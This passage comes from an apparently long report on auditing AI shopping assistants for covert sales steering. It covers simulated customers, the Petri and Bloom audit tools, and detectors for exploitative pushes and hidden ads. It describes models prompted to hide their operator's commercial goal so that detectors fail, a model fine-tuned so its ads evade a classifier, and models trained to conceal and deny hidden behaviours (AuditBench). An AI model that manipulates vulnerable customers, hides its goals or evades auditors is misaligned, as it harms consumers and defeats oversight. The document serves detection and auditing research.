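An assistant can't change what a simulated customer wants if her preferences are fixed, so the induced preference shift will always be zero. A question about design can still mislead the assistant about what she wants, but it can't make her care more about design.

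A language model that is simply told to act like a customer, by contrast, is too easy to persuade. It has no money to lose, and it can easily write a story in which the customer is gradually persuaded. In the belief-tracing study described earlier, Moore and colleagues tested a crude persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. On average, it changed the beliefs of ordinary simulated users more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, repetition shifted the simulated user's belief by 89 percentage points, while GPT-5 shifted it by less than one.

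The choice of simulator also changed which persuader looked strongest. With two ordinary simulators, mere repetition ranked first or second among six persuaders, ahead of several frontier models. It ranked last with a simulator that stored its beliefs as explicit probabilities and updated them by a rule. A ranking of shopping assistants by how much they manipulate could depend just as much on which simulator plays the customer.

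Models and people also find different arguments persuasive. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between them, with kappa between 0.08 and 0.18. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A simulated customer with that bias might ignore a sales pitch that plays on distress but trust one that cites an expert.

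*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that simulated changes of opinion matched real people's only when the simulator was given the person's actual starting opinion, and even then only for some models.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict how much a conversation will change someone's beliefs. 1,035 people discussed everyday problems with an assistant that sometimes had a hidden goal, such as promoting paid products. Four models then read the conversations and predicted how each person's belief had changed. Their predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46, which makes them useful for comparing groups but poor for predicting an individual's change. GPT-4o predicted too little change on average, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 predicted too much. These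 models are old, and newer ones may do better.

### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic has released two tools that automate much of an audit. To use Petri (October 2025), a researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. An auditor model then plays the user, makes up the system prompt and any tool results, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model scores the transcripts for traits such as deception. Bloom (December 2025) starts from a description of one behaviour, generates many situations that might provoke it, and measures how often and how strongly it appears.

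To test a shop assistant, the auditor could rewind to the question about the cord, give the opposite answer, and see whether the assistant still recommends the sponsor's machine. Bloom could produce hundreds of shopping situations faster than a person could write them.

But both tools look for bad behaviour, so the rates they find are not those ordinary customers would encounter. They also rely on judges that read transcripts, and Li's judge missed which users ended up with the wrong product. An auditor would have to supply the customers' valuations and calculate regret from the basket. If the tool writes its own system prompt, it tests the underlying model rather than the shop's deployed assistant, so the auditor would need to connect it to the shop's chat.

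### Making simulated customers more reliable

One fix is to train the simulator on human conversations. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) did this with more than 8,000 sales conversations involving crowdworkers. Its simulated customer slipped into the seller's role in 8.8% of cases, compared with 17.4% for GPT-4o. A simulator that stays in the customer's role may still buy too readily. Zhou and colleagues tested four models trained to imitate people, and none closed the gap between simulated and human behavior. When they rewrote one simulator's prompt to correct the faults they had found, its similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

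However the simulator was trained, the auditor can check it as the matchmaking study did, by giving it the first part of real conversations and comparing what it writes next with what the customers wrote. The auditor should check buyers and non-buyers separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

The auditor should also use several models to play the customers. Tannenbaum (2026) points out in *Selling in the Wild* that on the English part of the *Sell More, Play Less* benchmark, the same sales models' scores with two different simulated customers correlated at only 0.24. A result that appears with only one simulator may reflect the simulator more than the shop. Agreement among several is more convincing, but models trained in similar ways can share faults.

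Nobody knows how much a question changes a real customer's preferences, so the auditor should report results for a range of assumptions. In the earlier two-product example, the sponsored product's share after two questions about design ranged from 42% to 72%, depending on how much each question raised the customer's weight on design. Steering that appears even when preferences are fixed is the safest finding, because it requires no assumption about how easily people change their minds. If preferences can change, the auditor should calculate regret from the customer's original valuations, because the new ones would make a customer who was persuaded to prefer the cordless machine appear to have chosen well.

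Finally, a small trial with people can confirm the main result. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. By the formula in the previous section, confirming a rise in sponsored sales from 20% to 45% takes about 50 people in each group. Participants should state their preferences well before the chat and spend money they could otherwise keep, so that buying nothing is a real option. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) offers a useful design that pairs each real user of a shopping assistant with a simulated twin and compares their decisions and ratings.

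Some evidence suggests that a ranking from simulation can also apply to real customers. Tannenbaum's company sells an AI sales agent called Javo, which outscored the best general-purpose model tested on two simulated benchmarks, including SmartSalesBench. In the company's later randomised trial on 100 websites, Javo's conversion rate among visitors who used the chat was 21.6% higher, in relative terms, than that of an agent running on GPT-5.2. However, the absolute conversion rate was very different from the simulations. On the 20 sites that also had human sales staff, about 11% of the visitors who chatted with Javo converted.

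This is a single comparison, and the company tested its own product without independent review. The company's revenue figures also imply, oddly, that the sites earned less with the GPT-5.2 agent than with no agent.

### Conversations donated by real users

An auditor can also ask real customers to share their conversations. WildChat, a public collection from 2024, contains about a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. A consumer group could collect chats with shop assistants in a similar way. These chats would include customers' real budgets, hesitations and decisions to leave, and might reveal a tactic the auditor had not thought to test.

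But with donated conversations, unlike simulated ones, the auditor doesn't know what each customer really wanted and can't rerun the conversation without the commercial goal. Often the auditor doesn't know what the customer bought either. Javo's training data contained 4.6 million commercial conversations, collected with the users' consent, but only 17.4% were linked to an outcome. People also choose whether to donate, and those who feel cheated may be especially keen to take part.

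The two methods work better together. If several donors report that a shop's assistant asked about cords and never about budgets, the auditor can create simulated customers who make the same opening request but have different preferences and budgets. If nearly all of them end up with the same $290 machine, the donors' own tastes can't explain the pattern.

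## Detecting steering from conversation records

A regulator that reads complaints usually sees only the messages between the customer and the assistant. The same is true of a browser extension that checks chats as they happen, and may be true of a hosting platform if the shops keep their prompts private. None of them can remove the sponsor from the system prompt and rerun the conversation. They also can't rely on customers to report steering, since fewer than one in four people in the unlabelled persuasion groups studied by Salvi and colleagues reported any bias.

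An auditor reading a conversation record can ask whether a reply pushes an option, whether it exploits something the customer disclosed, and whether the push comes from the operator. A shop's assistant that recommends a cordless machine because it is lighter is pushing an option. An assistant that tells a customer who has said she feels anxious that buying today will put her mind at rest is exploiting what she disclosed. Neither reply shows that the operator, in this case the shop, asked for the sale, because models also push options without any commercial goal.

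### Detecting exploitation

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* tested detectors on replies that Jiang and colleagues had collected with and without an operator's goal. They trained the detectors on replies from nine open models whose prompts stated the goal openly, then tested them on new scenarios, on commercial models absent from the training data, and on other kinds of prompt, including one that told the model to hide its goal. Similarly, an outside auditor can generate training data but cannot know which model or prompt a shop uses.

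The hardest task was to distinguish sales pushes that exploit something the user had disclosed from ordinary sales talk. The test replies were split evenly between the two, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Detector | What it reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics on single words and word pairs | Reply | 64% |
| Best fine-tuned language model | Reply | 79% |
| Best fine-tuned language model | Customer's message and reply | 83% |
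| Three small models without special training | Message and reply | 52–53% |
| GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash without special training | Message and reply | 62% |

Two larger language models produced the labels, so the low scores of the untrained judges don't mean that language models can't recognise exploitation. But the larger models checked the reply sentence by sentence and knew which option the operator wanted, information an outside auditor doesn't have.

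The same reply can be exploitative or harmless depending on what the customer said. To test this, Jiang and colleagues replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now", and left the reply unchanged. When this changed the correct label, a detector that read both texts was right 96% of the time, while one that read only the reply did no better than chance. The judges found only 14% of the swapped pairs natural, but the detector that read both texts was still right on 94% of those.

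The detectors missed more exploitation when the customer was vulnerable. The best detector among the open models missed 29% of exploitative pushes aimed at customers with money worries, compared with 10% for customers who said money was no issue. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because sympathetic replies also mention the customer's troubles, so comfort and pressure share many of the same words. They recommend a lower threshold for flagging replies to such customers, or human review. A lower threshold would also flag more harmless sympathetic replies.

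Detectors also did worse on kinds of vulnerability that were missing from their training data. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%. It fell to 73% on a new kind of vulnerability, compared with 84% for a detector trained on the same number of replies covering all four kinds. The models used different tactics for each kind. They mostly offered distressed customers relief, and told customers who were short of money that the purchase was a saving or an investment. A detector trained on those replies might miss pressure on someone who has just been bereaved.

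### Why the operator's goal is harder to detect

When the prompt stated the operator's goal openly, detectors had an AUROC of 94.9% at distinguishing pushes that came from that goal from pushes that models made on their own. When the prompt told the model to hide its goal and write like a neutral adviser, the AUROC fell to 61.2% for the open models and 53.3% for the commercial ones. Detection of exploitation stayed at about 90%. Two human annotators who judged 50 of the pushes with hidden goals also struggled, getting 56% and 66% right.

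An assistant can sway a customer by exploiting what she said only if it does so in the text, with a phrase such as "Considering how tight things are right now." Anyone with her message and the reply can check how the assistant used her words. But the operator's goal is in the prompt, and the reply contains only its side effects, such as extra enthusiasm. The model can leave those out and still recommend the same product.

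Replies with hidden goals can still be detected. A detector trained on hidden-goal replies from the open models reached an AUROC of 95.5% on such replies. Replacing some of the original training data with these replies raised the AUROC for commercial models from 53.3% to 84.3%. The original detector had apparently learned the style of an open sales pitch, which disappeared when the goal was hidden.

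An auditor can't know in advance every way a model might be told to hide its goal. The detector trained on open goals scored 88.3% when the prompt told models to write like a caring friend, but 48.0%, no better than guessing, when the prompt asked for plain facts without sales language. Training on the open, caring-friend and plain-facts styles together gave 81.7% on the neutral-adviser style, so examples of other styles partly make up for having none of the style being tested. At 84.3%, a detector still ranks a random push that an operator asked for below a random spontaneous one about one time in six. This may be good enough for deciding which shops to question, but the detector's result is weak evidence against any one shop.

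### Finding covert advertisements

An easier task is to find an advertisement that a model has blended into an answer. In *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024) built a dataset by automatically inserting ads into answers from AI search engines. The dataset then became the training data for a competition at Touché, a research workshop where organisers test systems submitted by teams.

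*IU-NLP at Touché* (Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly perfect F1 scores of 0.99 to 1.00. F1 combines precision, the share of a detector's flags that are right, with recall, the share of ads it finds. These scores apparently come from the generated dataset on which the team trained its detectors. When the competition's organisers tested the team's two detectors on a newer, private set of 6,748 answers, the detectors scored 0.773 and 0.511. The higher score still won, ahead of the runner-up's 0.639, according to *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025* (Heineking, Zelch and colleagues, 2025). The team's weaker detector was right in 98% of its flags but found only 35% of the ads.

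Advertisers can also train a model to avoid detection. In another part of the competition, the same team fine-tuned a model to prefer ads that a judge found hard to spot. The organisers' classifier missed 27.9% of them, compared with 0.4% of ads that were stock sentences added to the answer.

Better detectors have since regained much of the lost accuracy. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on subtle ads, written by newer models, that gave factual reasons to buy. Detectors that compared pairs of sentences found between 59% and 81% of these ads. The best detector that labelled every word or part of a word found 99%, with hardly any false alarms. But the researchers had inserted every ad into a finished answer. They did not test answers that favour an advertiser from beginning to end, which they left for future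 work.

### Sales conversations without a product name

A commercial question path contains no inserted ad. In the data for Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026*, each ad's label gives the advertiser, the product and the position of the advertising text. One label covers both a question and a product description, but they appear in the same reply. After recommending coffee makers, the answer asks whether the user would also like cold brew on the go, and then names a bottle from a tea company. The vacuum cleaner assistant, by contrast, asks whether a cord would annoy the customer before naming any product, so a detector trained on such labels would have nothing to find.

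Deol and colleagues generated 630 conversations with a language model and classified each whole conversation as containing a recommendation the user had asked for, a recommendation nobody had asked for, or no recommendation. GPT-4 was right 65% of the time with only the definitions, and 86% after seeing one example of each kind. A small model of about 400 megabytes reached 79% and could run on users' own devices, so they wouldn't have to send their chats to anyone. Real conversations are probably harder to classify, because each synthetic one was written to fit one of the three labels.

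By these definitions, the vacuum cleaner questions count as "no-sales" until the assistant recommends a machine, and the conversation then counts as a requested recommendation. Both labels are correct, but neither records why the assistant never asked whether $150 was a firm limit.

A related problem is that detectors of exploitation can flag good shopping advice, because they look for replies that use what the customer disclosed as a reason to choose something. An honest assistant, for example, should recommend an upholstery brush to someone who mentions cat hair on her sofa. Jiang and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by studying only disclosures such as distress and money worries, and only goals that went against the model's own recommendation.

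An auditor with the shop's catalogue could instead calculate the measures described earlier, such as which of the sponsored product's weak points the assistant asked about. No published detector appears to do this with real conversation records.

### When most conversations are clean

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if steering is rare. Suppose 1% of conversations contain steering, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 conversations, 100 contain steering and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 80 of its 1,070 flags, about 7.5%, are correct.

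In general, if π is the share of conversations with steering, s the share of those the detector catches, and f the share of clean conversations it flags, then

precision = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

The table shows the precision of a detector that catches 80% of steering.

| Conversations with steering | Precision with 10% false alarms | Precision with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 99% |
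| 10% | 47% | 90% |
| 1% | 7.5% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 7% |

Most benchmarks correspond to the top row. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) used this formula to examine model judges on ten kinds of manipulation, one of them commercial. When GPT-4.1 was told which kind to look for, it flagged 10% of clean replies and missed 12% of manipulative ones. When it was asked only whether a reply was manipulative, both figures rose to about 20%. On that general question, the newer GPT-5.4 flagged fewer clean replies (10%) but missed more manipulative ones (27%).

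Srivastav and colleagues made the manipulation overt and confined it to single replies, so they regard their results as a best case for detection. They conclude that bans on manipulative AI, such as the EU's, will be hard to enforce until detection improves.

Jiang and colleagues also tested their detectors with exploitative pushes at a more realistic rate, 9.1% of replies. The best detector found 67% of these pushes, and 65% of the replies it flagged were exploitative. If only 1% of replies were exploitative and its error rates stayed the same, about 16% of its flags would be correct.

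A detector that checks each reply is more likely to raise a false alarm in a longer conversation. If it flags 10% of clean replies and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one reply in 65% of clean ten-turn conversations (1 − 0.9¹⁰). To lower that 65% to 10%, it would have to flag only about 1% of clean replies.

At a precision of 7.5%, a regulator's staff would find one case of steering in about every 13 flagged conversations, compared with one in every 100 chosen at random. Flagging could therefore save them a lot of reading, but a flag alone would be a poor basis for accusing a shop.

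### Pooling conversations by operator

Pooling conversations helps because the question changes from whether one conversation contains steering to whether one operator gets too many flags. With the same detector, 100 conversations from a clean operator should produce about 10 flags. If an operator steers in a fifth of its conversations, the expected number is

20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.1 = 24

An operator that doesn't steer has about a 1% chance of getting 18 or more flags, while the steering operator has about a 94% chance. A regulator could therefore investigate every operator with 18 or more flags without knowing which of the flagged conversations contained steering.

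The base-rate problem returns if few operators steer. If 10 of 1,000 operators steer in this way, the rule would pick out about nine of them and about 10 clean ones. More conversations from each operator solve this. With 400, the expected numbers are 40 for a clean operator and 96 for one that steers, and the two ranges hardly overlap.

Pooling conversations averages out random errors but doesn't remove a detector's bias. Many customers of a shop selling walking aids mention pain or worry, so a detector might flag 24% of the shop's conversations even if all of them are honest. The shop would then look like the steering operator, and more data would only make the regulator more confident of the wrong answer. The regulator should therefore compare shops that sell similar things, and have people read a random sample of each suspicious shop's conversations, both flagged and unflagged. It also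 needs conversations that are representative of the shop's customers, so it can't rely on complaints.

Pooling also doesn't help with steering that the detector can't detect. If the detector flags steered conversations only as often as clean ones, an operator that steers in a fifth of its conversations gets 10 flags, the same number as an operator that never steers. This is likely if a shop steers only through the questions it asks and the detector checks for ads or emotional pressure.

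Pooled records can still show patterns in those questions, such as a budget question that disappears whenever the sponsored machine is expensive.

A regulator could count flags without anyone collecting the conversations. A browser extension could run a small detector on the customer's device and send the regulator only the shop's name and whether the detector raised a flag. Checking for false alarms would still require some customers to share their full chats.

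### What more access adds

Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals. An investigator could then look up whether an operator had a goal. A registered goal doesn't prove steering, since GPT-6.1-sol, one of the 15 models in their study, hardly acted on the goals it received. Some goals could also be missing from the register, because an operator might hide its goal or not know what its model had learned from sales data.

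A system prompt shows what the operator asked for and lets an auditor run the matched comparison described earlier. The auditor needs the version that was in use during the conversation, because an operator can change the prompt quickly.

Logs can also cover every conversation, including those that ended without a complaint or a sale, and show the paid listings that the model received through its tools. An auditor who also has the shop's contracts might find a natural experiment. Suppose a sponsor starts paying on 1 March, and the share of conversations in which the assistant asks about the budget falls from 60% in February to 20% in March. A model update could also have caused the drop, so the auditor should check whether the share also fell at shops that use the same model but don't have that sponsor.

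If the goal came from training, an auditor may have to examine the model itself. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, self-promotion or secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to confess it. An automated investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, examined each version and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

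The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using only ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and did not need access to the target model's internals. With this tool, a second model wrote many pieces of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. The continuations sometimes included information the target had learned to deny.

Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped less. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on versions trained with documents describing the hidden behaviour and with the weaker of two methods for preventing confessions. They made little difference on versions trained with example conversations. One tool, meant to make the model more honest by altering its internal activity, reduced overall success to 22.3%.

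A shop assistant trained on sales conversations probably resembles the versions trained on examples, so the less encouraging results are more relevant. The investigator did reliably find self-promotion just by chatting, because it appeared in ordinary replies, but favouring a sponsor by leaving out a question would be much harder to notice.

A more capable investigator might do better, but ten guesses was already generous. None of these investigators could see the training data, unlike the successful teams in the exercise on hidden objectives described earlier. If a regulator can demand only one kind of access to a sales-trained model, for now it may learn more from the training data and reward function than from the model's internal activity.
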